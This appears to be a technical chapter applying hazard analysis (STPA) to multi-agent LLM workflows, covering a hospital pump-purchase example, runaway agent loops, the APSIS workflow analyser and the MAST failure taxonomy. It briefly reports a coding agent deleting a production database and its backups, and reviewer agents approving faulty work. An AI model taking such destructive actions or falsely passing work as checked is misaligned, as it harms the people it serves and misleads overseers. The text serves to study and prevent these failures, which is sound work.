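The hospital, pumps and recalls in this example are invented, but the workflow copies the design of Anthropic's Research system. A hospital buyer asks the assistant which model of infusion pump to buy. An infusion pump delivers fluids or drugs to a patient at a controlled rate. The lead agent starts three workers, one each for prices, recalls and regulation. Here, a recall is a notice to correct or return a faulty device.

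The buyer and the ward staff want to prevent three losses:

- L-1: A pump injures a patient through a fault that was already public.
- L-2: The hospital pays for pumps that it cannot use.
- L-3: Wards run short of pumps because the purchase comes too late.

Three hazards lead to them:

- H-1: The buyer holds a recommendation for pumps with an uncorrected recall, and the recommendation omits the recall [L-1, L-2].
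- H-2: The buyer holds a recommendation for pumps that the hospital may not legally use [L-2].
- H-3: The order is due and the buyer has no usable recommendation [L-3].

The hospital's technicians may notice an omitted recall when the pumps arrive. But the research workflow does not control what the technicians do, so its designers should not rely on them.

The buyer is at the top of the control structure and gives the lead agent the question. The lead agent is above the three workers and has three commands: assign a subtask, accept a report, and stop the research, which means starting no more workers and writing the recommendation. Each worker controls its own search tools, reads what they return, and reports to the lead agent. As in Anthropic's 2025 system, the workers do not communicate with one another, and the lead agent cannot reach a worker until that worker has finished. The citation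 agent receives the finished recommendation and the source documents, adds the citations, and passes the result to the buyer without sending anything back to the lead agent.

The diagram should include "accept" as a separate step because this gives program code a point at which to check a worker's report. Many products have no such command, so the report enters the lead agent's context and the lead agent either builds on it or asks for more.

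The lead agent's process model has to include which pumps are candidates, which of them each worker has covered, and what remains unknown. A worker's prose report may omit the last two. If a worker writes "pump A has an open recall", the lead agent learns nothing about pump D, not even whether the worker checked it.

The next table lists one unsafe control action of each type for the lead agent's three commands. A full analysis would have several entries in most cells.

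| How the command is unsafe | Assign subtask | Accept report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No worker gets the task of checking a candidate for recalls [H-1] | The lead agent keeps returning a complete report for more work as the order date approaches [H-3] | The lead agent starts more workers when every candidate already has an answer [H-3] |
| Given | The lead agent assigns a recall check for the wrong model of a pump [H-1] | The lead agent accepts a recall report that leaves out a candidate [H-1] | The lead agent ends the research when two reports disagree about a pump's approval [H-2] |
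| Too early, too late or out of order | The lead agent assigns the recall check before anyone has chosen the candidates [H-1] | The lead agent accepts a recall report weeks before the order, and a new recall follows [H-1] | The lead agent ends the research before the regulation report arrives [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The recall check ends at a time limit with some candidates unchecked [H-1] | Not applicable | Not applicable |

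These entries cover one command by one agent at a time, so the analyst also needs the unsafe combinations from STPA-Teaming.

### Who checks for recalls

Any of the three workers might check a pump for recalls. The price worker may come across a recall notice on a dealer's page, and the regulation worker will probably visit the regulator's website. Each worker either checks or doesn't, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations for each pump.

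| Price worker checks | Recall worker checks | Regulation worker checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Gap |
| Yes | No | No | One check |
| No | Yes | No | One check |
| No | No | Yes | One check |
| Yes | Yes | No | Overlap |
| Yes | No | Yes | Overlap |
| No | Yes | Yes | Overlap |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Overlap |

In one pattern no worker checks for recalls, in three exactly one does, and in four more than one does. The pattern with no check is plainly hazardous. The patterns with one check are acceptable only if the right worker does the checking and uses a suitable source. If only the price worker looks for recalls, and looks only at pages written by the pump's sellers, the table shows one check but the hospital has little protection.

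Overlaps mostly waste money, but they are sometimes useful. A hospital might require two independent checks for a device that can injure patients, and then the three patterns with only one check would also be unsafe. An overlap becomes hazardous when the workers contradict each other and the lead agent picks the more convenient answer. It can also create false confidence, for example if two workers read the same dealer's page and the lead agent counts their reports as two independent confirmations.

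The analyst has to apply the table to each pump separately. If a recall worker covers three of four candidate pumps, those three have one check each, but the fourth may have a gap. A table for "recalls" as a whole would show a check and hide the gap.

### A vague assignment

The lead agent tells the recall worker to "look into safety problems with hospital infusion pumps". Meanwhile, the price worker finds offers for four models, A to D. The recall worker does not have this list and picks three well-known models, A, B and C. It correctly reports an open recall for A and none for B or C. The regulation worker returns a list of approved pumps that includes all four.

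D is the cheapest, and the lead agent has found no recall for it in any report, so it recommends D. D has an open recall, so the buyer has received the recommendation described in H-1. Every worker did what the lead agent asked, and every sentence in their reports is true. The citation agent finds good sources for D's price and approval, but it doesn't check for recalls because the recommendation makes no claim about them.

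A more precise instruction would help, but it would not remove the problem. A worker told to "list all open recalls of infusion pumps in this country" could find a hundred notices, shorten the list, and drop the one about D. Anthropic's guide recommends an orchestrator with workers for subtasks that hardly depend on each other. The recall check depends on the price check, although prices, recalls and regulation look like independent subtasks. Which recalls matter depends on which pumps are for sale, and the price worker is still drawing up that list.

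The designer can repair this by splitting the research into two stages. One worker draws up the list of candidates, and the lead agent then gives the same list to all three workers. The added stage gives up some of the time saved by running workers and tools in parallel, which Anthropic reports cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. The delay hardly matters for a purchase that takes weeks.

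A shared store would also close the gap in the assignments, because the recall worker could see each pump as soon as the price worker added it. But Anthropic warns that without a coordinator, agents that share a store may duplicate work, pursue contradictory approaches, or keep responding to each other's entries without reaching an answer. The hospital would then have the harder problem of deciding when the research is complete.

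### A summary that drops a caveat

Now suppose the list is complete and the recall worker checks every pump on it. Pump B once had a software fault that could silence its alarm. The manufacturer corrected the fault in version 4, and the recall is closed for pumps that run version 4 or later. The worker reports "B: one recall, closed with software version 4". The lead agent writes "B: no open recalls" in its draft.

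The price worker has found B at a 20% discount from a dealer clearing last year's stock, which runs version 3. The lead agent recommends B at the discounted price, and the citation agent links "no open recalls" to the notice that closed the recall. The buyer orders pumps whose alarms may fail, with a citation that appears to confirm they are safe.

The version number mattered because of the dealer's old stock, which a different worker had found, but it looked like a detail when the lead agent shortened the sentence. The recall worker could not have known that the number mattered, and the price worker had no reason to report which software the pumps ran. An instruction to "keep important caveats" therefore does not solve the problem, because nobody who reads only one report can tell which caveats are important.

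Saving the full recall report in a file keeps the version number available, but the lead agent still has to open the file and compare it with the dealer's offer. A safer design has the recall worker enter the affected versions in a separate field, which program code copies unchanged into the recommendation next to the pump's name. The buyer then sees "recall applies to software before version 4" regardless of what the lead agent writes.

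Both invented scenarios show that the design permits these losses, but not how often they would occur. Developers could estimate the frequency by planting a recall or a caveat in test documents and counting how often it reaches the buyer.

### Which constraints code can enforce

The analyst now turns the unsafe control actions and scenarios into safety constraints. Ordinary code can enforce some of these whatever the agents do. Others depend on the meaning of a text, so code can check them only in part.

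| Safety constraint | What code can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The research must not stop until every candidate has a recall result | Refuse the stop command while a result is missing | A worker may enter a wrong result |
| A recall result must come from the regulator's database | Look in the tool log for a search on that model | A misspelt model name may return nothing |
| The buyer must see which units a recall covers | Copy the field into the recommendation | The buyer may overlook it |
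| The recommended units must lie outside every open recall | Compare version numbers if both reports contain them | Some notices describe the affected units only in prose |
| The research must end in time for the order | Stop all workers at a deadline and mark unfinished checks | The recommendation may be incomplete |
| Each assignment must fit the buyer's need | Reject an assignment without a list of pumps, a source and an output format | A complete assignment may still be the wrong one |

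Two of these rules can conflict. The research must end at the deadline, but it must not end while a recall result is missing. The recall field therefore needs a third value, "not checked", besides "recall" and "no recall". The program can then stop on time, and the recommendation shows that the check is missing. Without that value, a worker that has run out of time would have to guess.

Checking the tool log is more reliable than asking the worker whether it searched, because the log records the calls the worker made, while the worker's report contains only what the model wrote about them. Code can confirm from the log that the worker searched for "pump D", but not that it understood the notice that came back. For a device that can injure patients, a person should read the recall notice for the recommended model before the hospital orders it. This takes far less time than reading the notices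 for every candidate.

The hospital could introduce all of these rules itself, because it sets the objectives and permissions of every agent in the workflow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this arrangement "singular governance". If a dealer's own agent supplied the prices, the hospital could check them but could not change how that agent worked.

### A calendar agent with enforceable rules

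Doshi and colleagues have published the closest precedent for turning a hazard analysis into rules in code. They analyse a single agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after a user edits a calendar. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. In their example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in the email announcing the change.

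Doshi and colleagues begin their version of STPA with the people affected. A leak of private information is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late notification is a loss to the other attendees, who value prompt notice. They then consider which system behaviours could cause these losses and which losses are serious enough to address. They arrive at two requirements. Notification emails must include only essential details of the event unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell every other attendee about a change. This is a shortened form of STPA, since they do not draw a control structure or tabulate unsafe control actions.

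A program cannot judge what counts as an essential detail, so Doshi and colleagues replace the privacy requirement with a rule about where data may go. All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so its title must not reach him. The program can enforce this by tracking which event the title came from, without recognising the title as sensitive. The notification requirement becomes a rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

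They sort such rules into four groups. Some data flows or sequences of tool calls are always blocked, some are required, some are allowed without asking the user, and some need the user's confirmation. A separate program would inspect each tool call before it runs, so the agent could not bypass the rules.

The privacy rule is hard to apply because once the agent has listed all the events, its context contains private details that any later email might draw on. Blocking every email after a listing would stop the agent from doing its job. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or using approved email templates. They also suggest asking users for confirmation only where a mistake would matter, such as in emails to people outside the company, because users who see too many requests start to ignore them.

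All of this depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, so that each tool would have to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far others can trust its output. A company can probably rely on such labels for its own tools, but somebody would have to verify the labels on tools from an open market.

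To test the idea, they described the tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a language for logical models. Alloy's analyser examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length and looks for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the participants. This is stronger evidence than a series of successful trials because it covers every sequence within the limit. But the result applies only to the tools as modelled, does not measure how useful a real agent would remain, and offers no protection if a label is wrong.

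Some of the pump constraints have the same form. "No stop before every candidate has a recall result" is a rule about order, and "only the regulator's database may fill the recall field" is a rule about where data may come from. The lost caveat needs the opposite of a privacy rule, because the danger is that information fails to arrive. The group of compulsory flows could include a rule that the affected versions must reach the buyer, so that nobody has to decide in advance whether the version number will matter.

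### Published analyses of multi-agent workflows

It is hard to find published work that applies every step of STPA to an orchestrator and several language-model workers. Most analyses concern one model or agent and the people around it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. Their diagram has a human controller above a process that contains an AI. They exclude AI controllers and leave systems with multiple agents to later work. Both exclusions apply to the pump workflow, in which an AI agent directs other AI agents.

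Other studies come close. Hong, Timperley and Kästner's *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines a system in which language models call outside services, and analyzes a command that data scientists use to modify those models. It also uses language models with a checklist to search for unsafe control actions, and reports that the search was systematic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the hazard of a mismatch between a deployed model's capabilities and its safeguards. The resulting constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

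*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers are the model, a layer of validators, a program that takes votes, a gate for exporting results and an engineer on call. The hazards found include a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the tool's whole analysis. These hazards resemble the early "accept" and "stop" commands in the pump example, although the workflow has no lead agent that assigns research to workers.

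The argument for looking beyond single agents predates these analyses. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares the weaknesses of AI agents with known human errors and proposes making the whole system safe instead of relying on each agent to behave well. Hospitals already take this approach with their staff, using checklists and second signatures for tasks that competent people sometimes get wrong.

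There is still little evidence that STPA improves real agent products. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, says the approach of Doshi and colleagues gives explicit reasons for each rule but still needs a working policy engine, studies with developers and tests in real workflows. The survey also lists as unresolved how developers should establish, approve and revise safety requirements that cover everyone affected. In the pump example, the buyer asks the question and the developers write the constraints, but the patients bear the most serious loss.

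## Two agents in an endless loop: faults in how a workflow is wired

In a widely repeated story from 2025, two agents sent each other requests for eleven days, and the company that ran them received a bill for $47,000. Unlike the hospital's lead agent, they had no command for ending their work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, use the story to introduce APSIS, a program that searches a workflow's code for such faults before the workflow runs. They write that a run with proper limits should have cost less than $50.

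### Where the $47,000 story comes from

Engineer Teja Kusireddy first described the case in a Medium post, and the news site Tech Startups reported it in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original account and identifies the company as GetOnStack. Four agents researched market data for users. "Agent A" asked "Agent B" for help, B asked A for clarification, and neither had the information or the logic to end the exchange.

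The analysing and verifying roles were added to the story later. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces them to Tech Startups, and okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, calls them illustrative. Chen and colleagues took the $50 figure from Anhaia's post, which doesn't report it as a measurement but suggests it as a spending cap per conversation that would have stopped the loop early.

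The reported weekly charges for model use were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 of the $47,000 total. According to okodi, the rest went on infrastructure and computing that the original account did not itemise. The loop lasted eleven days, so it cannot have run through all four weeks and caused only part of the $25,658.

GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns readers that the account is also a product pitch. okodi is building a monitoring product, and Anhaia's post advertises a book. Neither adds an invoice, a log or a second witness, so GetOnStack's account is the only evidence for the amount.

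The mechanism has better support. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A single agent at a financial company found a corrupted record in the accounts, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to repair the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Chen and colleagues also found loops without working limits in public software projects, where anyone can inspect the code.

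### Three links and no exit

A few lines of code can create an endless loop. The following example, adapted from Chen and colleagues, is in the style of LangGraph, a framework in which developers build a workflow from named steps and links.

```
workflow.add_edge("research", "analyse")
workflow.add_edge("analyse", "verify")
workflow.add_edge("verify", "analyse")
```

Each line passes control from the first step to the second. The verifier always sends the work back to the analyser, whatever its verdict on the draft, and no line leads from either step to the end of the workflow. Chen and colleagues present their version as the source code of the $47,000 run, but the original account describes agents that messaged each other, so the code is probably a reconstruction. LangGraph also limits the number of steps, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists this limit among frameworks' safeguards.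 With the limit in force, a workflow wired this way would stop with an error message.

In STPA terms, the verifier's only control action is "revise". It lacks an "accept" action that would send the draft to the user. An analyst could miss this gap in the third step, because the table of unsafe control actions covers only commands that exist. The list of responsibilities reveals the gap, because no one is assigned to decide when the draft is good enough.

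The design needs a "stop" command as well as an "accept" command, because the verifier might never accept. A controller above both agents should hold the "stop" command, and it needs feedback on how many passes the agents have made and how much they have spent. GetOnStack had no limit on repetitions and no real-time cost monitoring. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a program is running and responding, so two agents in a loop look healthy.

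### How APSIS reads a workflow

APSIS is a static analyser, so it examines a program without running it. This suits faults with irreversible effects, such as deleted data or spent money. It works in three stages.

A separate translator for each framework first converts the workflow into a common form. Chen and colleagues define a workflow as *W* = (*V*, *E*, Σ, κ, λ). *V* is the set of steps, and *E* is the set of links between them. Each link has a type, such as carrying data, passing control or attaching a tool. Σ is the set of channels, which are named slots of shared state. κ gives the kind of each step, such as agent, tool, human checkpoint or router (a step that chooses which branch runs next).

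The last element, λ, holds labels for behaviour that the shape of the graph does not show. One label marks an input as required, and another gives a step's role. Each channel also has a merge rule for when two steps write to it at once. The rule might combine both values or keep only the last.

In the second stage, APSIS works out facts that follow from the graph, such as which steps can reach which others. It then compares the result with twelve patterns of faults. The pattern for an endless loop is, slightly simplified:

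fault(*C*) if cycle(*C*) and not bounded(*C*)

Here *C* is a group of steps in which every step can reach every other, or a single step that links to itself. "Bounded" means the group has a suitable exit. In the example, the analyser and the verifier can reach each other. The research step can reach both, but neither can reach it, so *C* contains only the analyser and the verifier. This group has no exit, and APSIS reports the pair as the source of the fault.

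The kind of exit a loop needs depends on the framework. In some visual tools, where developers draw the workflow on screen, a loop needs a dedicated loop element. In frameworks where steps run as data arrives, a link that can lead out of the cycle is enough. If APSIS cannot determine where a link goes, it treats the link as unsafe, so it may raise a false alarm but is less likely to miss a fault.

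### Six kinds of wiring fault

Chen and colleagues drew up six categories from 31 bug reports. The table gives an example of each category from the reports they collected or the projects they examined.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step can never start, or a loop never ends | A counter of an agent's failures keeps returning to zero, so it never reaches its cap |
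| Broken data handoffs | A step sends data that the receiver cannot accept | A screening step issues a verdict of a type that no later step accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads nowhere or to the wrong step | A route names "researcher_tool_node", but the step's name is "researcher_tools" |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite or wrongly share data | Parallel workers write to one channel, and only the last result survives |
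| Unwired subflows | A workflow nested in another lacks an input | The inner workflow waits for an answer that the outer one never delivers |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step exceeds its role, or a human check comes at the wrong point | The manager of a group discussion, who should only assign turns, has tools of its own |

Simultaneous writes can be lost in much the same way as when two agents edit one file, a problem discussed earlier with the timing of handovers. APSIS found a case in an example program that NVIDIA publishes with its NeMo Agent Toolkit. The program splits a batch of material among parallel steps, and each writes a summary to the same channel, which had no merge rule. If two steps finished in the same round, either one summary silently overwrote the other or the program crashed. The fault appeared only with batches large enough to produce simultaneous writes, so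 a developer who tried the example on a small batch would have seen correct output.

Suppose three workers find four, three and five relevant documents, and the channel keeps only the last list to arrive. If the third worker finishes last, the report draws on only five of the twelve documents. All three workers did their jobs, and nothing in the report shows that seven documents are missing.

NVIDIA's developers added a merge rule. That is the right repair for summaries, which can sit side by side, but no merge rule can determine which of two contradictory prices is correct. APSIS also treats two steps as simultaneous whenever neither can reach the other. It would therefore count two alternative branches as simultaneous even though only one of them runs, which could produce false alarms.

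Shared storage can do damage even when no data is lost. In one project, all customers who used the system at the same time shared a single memory store. Concurrent runs also kept their identifiers in the same slot, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. Someone who approved a harmless action in one run might release a different action in another.

The screening verdict in the table shows why a broken handoff can be a safety problem. The screening step checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The step may recognise every attack and score perfectly when tested alone, but its verdict has no effect if no later step can receive it.

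A workflow may ask for human approval before any agent has produced something to approve, or run two approvals in a row when the second should depend on the outcome of the first. In one project, the final revision of an answer went out without passing the reviewer. Chen and colleagues also cite a bug report in which a person could approve an agent's action but attempts to edit or reject it failed, even though a control diagram would show that person as having full authority over the agent.

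### What the numbers support

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public bug trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow faults. About three quarters of these faults depend on how steps and channels behave and are not visible in the graph's shape. The study counted a fault only if the workflow's structure or labels differed between the faulty and repaired versions. It excluded reports about poor model output, so its count is little help in estimating how many failures of working products come from wiring.

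The main test paired 135 faulty workflows from six frameworks with their repaired versions. APSIS found about 113 of the 135 faults (84%). It also raised false alarms on about 11 of the repaired versions, so 91% of its warnings were correct. The frameworks' built-in checks found none of the faults.

The 91% depends on half of the test programs being faulty. If only 100 of 1,000 workflows had a fault and the rates stayed the same, APSIS would find 84 of them and raise 72 false alarms among the other 900, so only 54% of its warnings would be correct. That may still be acceptable for a check that takes less than a second per workflow, but developers would have to examine more false warnings.

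A version of APSIS without the behavioural patterns found half of the faults, and adding the patterns revealed 46 more. The gain was largest for stalled and runaway workflows, where the share of faults found rose from 24% to 81%, and for corrupted shared state, where it rose from 31% to 81%.

Three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, read the same code without tools, so they could not run it to check a suspicion. They found 77 to 88% of the faults but also raised false alarms on 49 to 67% of the repaired versions. Newer models may well do better.

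APSIS also found 36 previously unreported faults in 21 public code repositories. The maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One was in LangChain's own function for creating agents, which crashed if every pending tool call already had an answer. These finds are the most convincing evidence that the tool is useful, because the maintainers agreed that the faults were real. But Chen and colleagues do not say how many of its warnings in these projects were false.

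The paper's stated limitations mostly concern upkeep, since frameworks change quickly and each new one needs its own translator. A more serious doubt is that the fault patterns and the 135 test cases come from the same collection of reports, and the paper doesn't say whether any of the 31 reports used to write the patterns were also used as test cases. If they were, the 84% is somewhat inflated.

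### What a wiring check cannot settle

A hazard analysis would probably miss many of the faults that APSIS finds, and a program is better suited to finding them. An analyst who drew the NVIDIA example would draw every arrow correctly, because the mistake is in the declaration of one channel. A misspelt route would not show up in the drawing either.

However, people have to specify which outcomes a program should help prevent. Chen and colleagues open with a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a company's production database and all its backups within seconds. The workflow had a credential with excessive rights and did not require a person to confirm the deletion. Yet the main approval patterns in APSIS concern the order and position of existing human checks, not destructive actions that have no check before them. To write a pattern for such actions, somebody must first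 decide which ones are destructive enough to need a person's consent, which the analyst does when listing losses and hazards.

Checks of a workflow's wiring also can't detect errors in what a message means. In the pump example, the recall worker sent text and the lead agent accepted text, so the handoff that lost the software version would pass any data-type check.

A wiring check also cannot show whether a workflow will ever leave a loop that has an exit. Suppose the developers repair the three-line example by adding a link from the verifier to the end of the workflow, to be followed when the verifier approves the draft. If the verifier approves each draft with probability *q*, independently of earlier passes, the loop continues beyond *N* passes only if the verifier rejects the first *N* drafts, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*N*.

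| Chance of approval per pass | More than 10 passes | More than 20 passes | More than 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With *q* = 0.2, runs take five passes on average, but about one in nine is still unfinished after ten. The last row describes an impossible task. The graph is the same in all four rows, so a check of the graph alone cannot distinguish them. APSIS flagged one loop whose only exit depended on a value set by the model, and the maintainers confirmed the fault. The warning showed that the loop had no limit of its own, but not how often the model would fail to set the value.

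Agents are sometimes given impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues cite Devin, a coding agent that worked for over a day on a deployment it could not complete. Real passes are also not independent. A verifier may repeat the same objection each time, or it may find something new to criticise in every expanded draft, which is how okodi imagines the $47,000 loop. A freeCodeCamp tutorial recommends defining what counts as done before the loop starts. This should raise *q* for tasks that the agents can finish, but it does not help with impossible ones.

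A long run of rejections is also evidence that the task is impossible. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and that the verifier approves each of the others with probability 0.2 per pass. After ten passes, about 102 solvable tasks remain unfinished alongside the 50 impossible ones. After twenty, about 11 solvable tasks remain, so roughly four fifths of the unfinished tasks are impossible. Passes 11 to 20 complete about 91 tasks and passes 21 to 30 only about 10, while the impossible tasks use 500 passes in each period. At some point, the few remaining successes no longer justify more passes.

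### A limit outside the agents

Like Anthropic's rules on the number of workers, an instruction in the verifier's prompt such as "stop after ten passes" would not guarantee compliance. Ordinary program code has to count the passes and end the run regardless of what either agent replies.

Counting passes does not fully control the cost. If the agents send the whole earlier conversation to the model each time, the second pass costs about twice as much as the first and the third about three times as much. Ten passes then cost 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as much as the first, and a hundred cost 5,050 times as much. The workflow therefore also needs a spending limit. The accounting agent in Churchill's case spent its $50,000 in under an hour, so an alert read the next morning would have come too late.

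Anhaia offers code with three safeguards: a limit of ten steps, a budget of one dollar, and a detector that stops the run when an agent calls the same tool twice with identical input. The detector takes little compute, but a single changed word makes the input count as new, so it would miss two agents that keep rephrasing the same request. It can also stop a legitimate retry, so Anhaia suggests a higher threshold for calls that an agent may safely repeat.

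In Anhaia's code, the step limit and the budget both reset each time the program starts an agent. Suppose the analyser contacts the verifier through a tool that starts the verifier with the same code, and the verifier contacts the analyser in the same way. Each call then begins with no steps used and a full dollar to spend, so the two agents can keep calling each other without either one reaching its limit.

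*When Agents Do Not Stop*, which presents another static analyser for endless loops, argues that a check must determine whether a limit covers the whole loop, not just whether the code contains a limit. Chen and colleagues' findings include two inadequate limits, the failure counter that kept returning to zero and a step limit that the program could never reach.

The limit should therefore apply to the whole task. The program creates one counter and one budget when the user's request arrives, counts every agent's calls against both, and doesn't let any agent reset them. If several agents work at once, the program must also reserve money for each call before it starts. Otherwise, two agents could both try to spend the same last dollar.

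Stopping is also a control action, and it can come too early. With *q* = 0.2, a limit of ten passes cuts off 11% of the runs that would eventually have succeeded. Raising the limit to 21 brings this below 1%, but impossible tasks then run for more passes. When a run reaches its limit, the program should mark the draft as unapproved, attach the verifier's last objections, and let a person decide whether to continue, change the task or give up. If the agents can also act on the outside world, the program must record what they have already done. A payment workflow that stops after the bank transfer but before the ledger entry could pay the same bill again when somebody restarts it.

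## Teams of agents that write software: failed handoffs and checks

A verifier that can end a loop can also end it wrongly, by accepting faulty work. There are many examples in simulated software companies, where agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer turn a user's request into a program. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined the records of such teams and of several other multi-agent systems. They listed 14 failure modes in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later researchers have applied to other workflows.

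### How the list came about

Experts read more than 150 runs from five frameworks, two of which, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate software companies. The experts noted whatever went wrong, without a prepared list of faults, and then grouped similar notes.

To test the definitions, three people labelled the same runs independently. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

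κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most modes are absent from most runs. If a mode occurs in 10% of runs, two people who label at random at that rate will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero.

The annotators' agreement (kappa) was only 0.24 on the first five runs. They then rewrote the definitions together and reached 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five. The study's reported kappa of 0.88 is the average of these two figures. It shows that the annotators could consistently apply definitions they had worked out together to ten runs, but outsiders who had only the written definitions might agree less.

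OpenAI's model o1 then labelled a larger set of runs. It found 77% of the faults the experts had marked, and 83% of the labels it assigned matched theirs. The October 2025 version of the study covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Of the labels, 44.2% concern system design, 32.3% misalignment between agents, and 23.5% verification. One run can receive several labels, so these are not the percentages of runs with each kind of fault.

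The shares also changed between versions, with verification falling from 31.4% of labels in an early count to 21.3% in April 2025. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed-rule checks at handoffs, omits the frequencies of individual modes because they differ between revisions. The ranking of common and rare modes is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

### A chess program that passed review

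In ChatDev, agents playing managers discuss what the product should do, a programmer writes it, and a reviewer checks it. The result of each phase goes to the next. One of its tasks was a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4" for moving the queen to d4.

Cemri and colleagues describe two failures in ChatDev's chess task. They present them as separate examples, so the two may come from different runs. In one, the program asked players for two pairs of coordinates, for the piece's present square and its destination, instead of accepting standard chess notation. In the other, the reviewer checked only whether the code compiled. It neither ran the game nor compared it with the rules of chess, so it passed a program that mishandled invalid input and was unplayable.

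They label the wrong format "disobey task specification", which could describe several sequences of events. The managers may have left the notation out of the requirements they passed on. The programmer may have received the requirement and ignored it, perhaps because coordinates are easier to program. Or the requirement may have dropped out of the programmer's context before it wrote the input code. The first scenario calls for comparing the requirements with the user's request, the second for testing the program, and the third for including the request in the programmer's input at every step.

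The first scenario is plausible because, in other ChatDev runs, the chief product officer agent ended discussions with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the constraints.

In STPA terms, the reviewer gives the "accept" command when the program doesn't do what the user asked for. Its feedback comes from the compiler, which doesn't check the program against the rules of chess or the user's request. The control structure needs two more feedback paths to the reviewer, one from the running program and one from the user's original request. The reviewer could then enter "e4" as the first move and see whether a pawn advances to that square. It could also enter "Ke5", an impossible first move, and see whether the program rejects it.

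A programmer agent may not act on the feedback it receives. In another ChatDev run, the task was to build a word-guessing game similar to Wordle. The programmer exchanged messages with other roles over seven cycles but never updated its first version, and the finished game had only five words. Ordinary code could have compared the versions after each cycle and reported that nothing had changed.

### What the repairs achieved

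Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev. First, they rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation and the reviewer had to consider unusual cases specific to the task. Second, they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until it reached a limit on the number of rounds. The second repair supplied the "accept" and "stop" commands that the analyser and verifier in the endless loop had lacked.

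The original ChatDev completed 8 of 32 programming tasks correctly (25.0%). It completed 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new structure, which still failed on 19. The gain of five tasks is weak evidence that the new structure helps. Even if the new structure completed every task that the original had, five changes all in the same direction would occur by chance one time in 16.

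In a trial on 200 mathematics exercises, the value of a repair depended on the model as well as the workflow. With GPT-4, a rewritten prompt that included a verification step improved the results significantly, but splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier did not (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes helped (p = 0.03).

In a later tutorial, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used automatic labels to redesign a small workflow. They replaced a redundant agent with one the workflow lacked and let the agents keep a memory between steps. Performance rose by 53% with the same model. They chose this single example to demonstrate their own labelling tool, but it shows how a developer can use such labels to find structural faults.

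### Faulty checks with newer models

Most of the teams in the original study ran on models that are long out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the study's list of failure modes to newer models working on investigation tasks. "Incorrect verification" was the mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

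Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves its own wrong answer has verified it incorrectly. The figures for successful runs are more informative. With two of the three models, almost half of the successful runs contained a faulty check, so a correct result did not prove that the checking worked. A developer who counts only correct answers would miss a broken check until a task needed it. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses the list to diagnose a related problem, "illusory coordination", in teams whose arrangement adapts through training.

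### The 14 modes in the control structure

The next table groups the modes by where the flaw lies in the control structure. Shares are rounded percentages of all labels in the October 2025 version, and some examples are invented.

| Place | Failure mode | Share | Example in a software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Disobeying the task specification | 12% | The programmer builds the wrong input format |
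| Command | Disobeying the role specification | 2% | The product officer makes the chief executive's decision |
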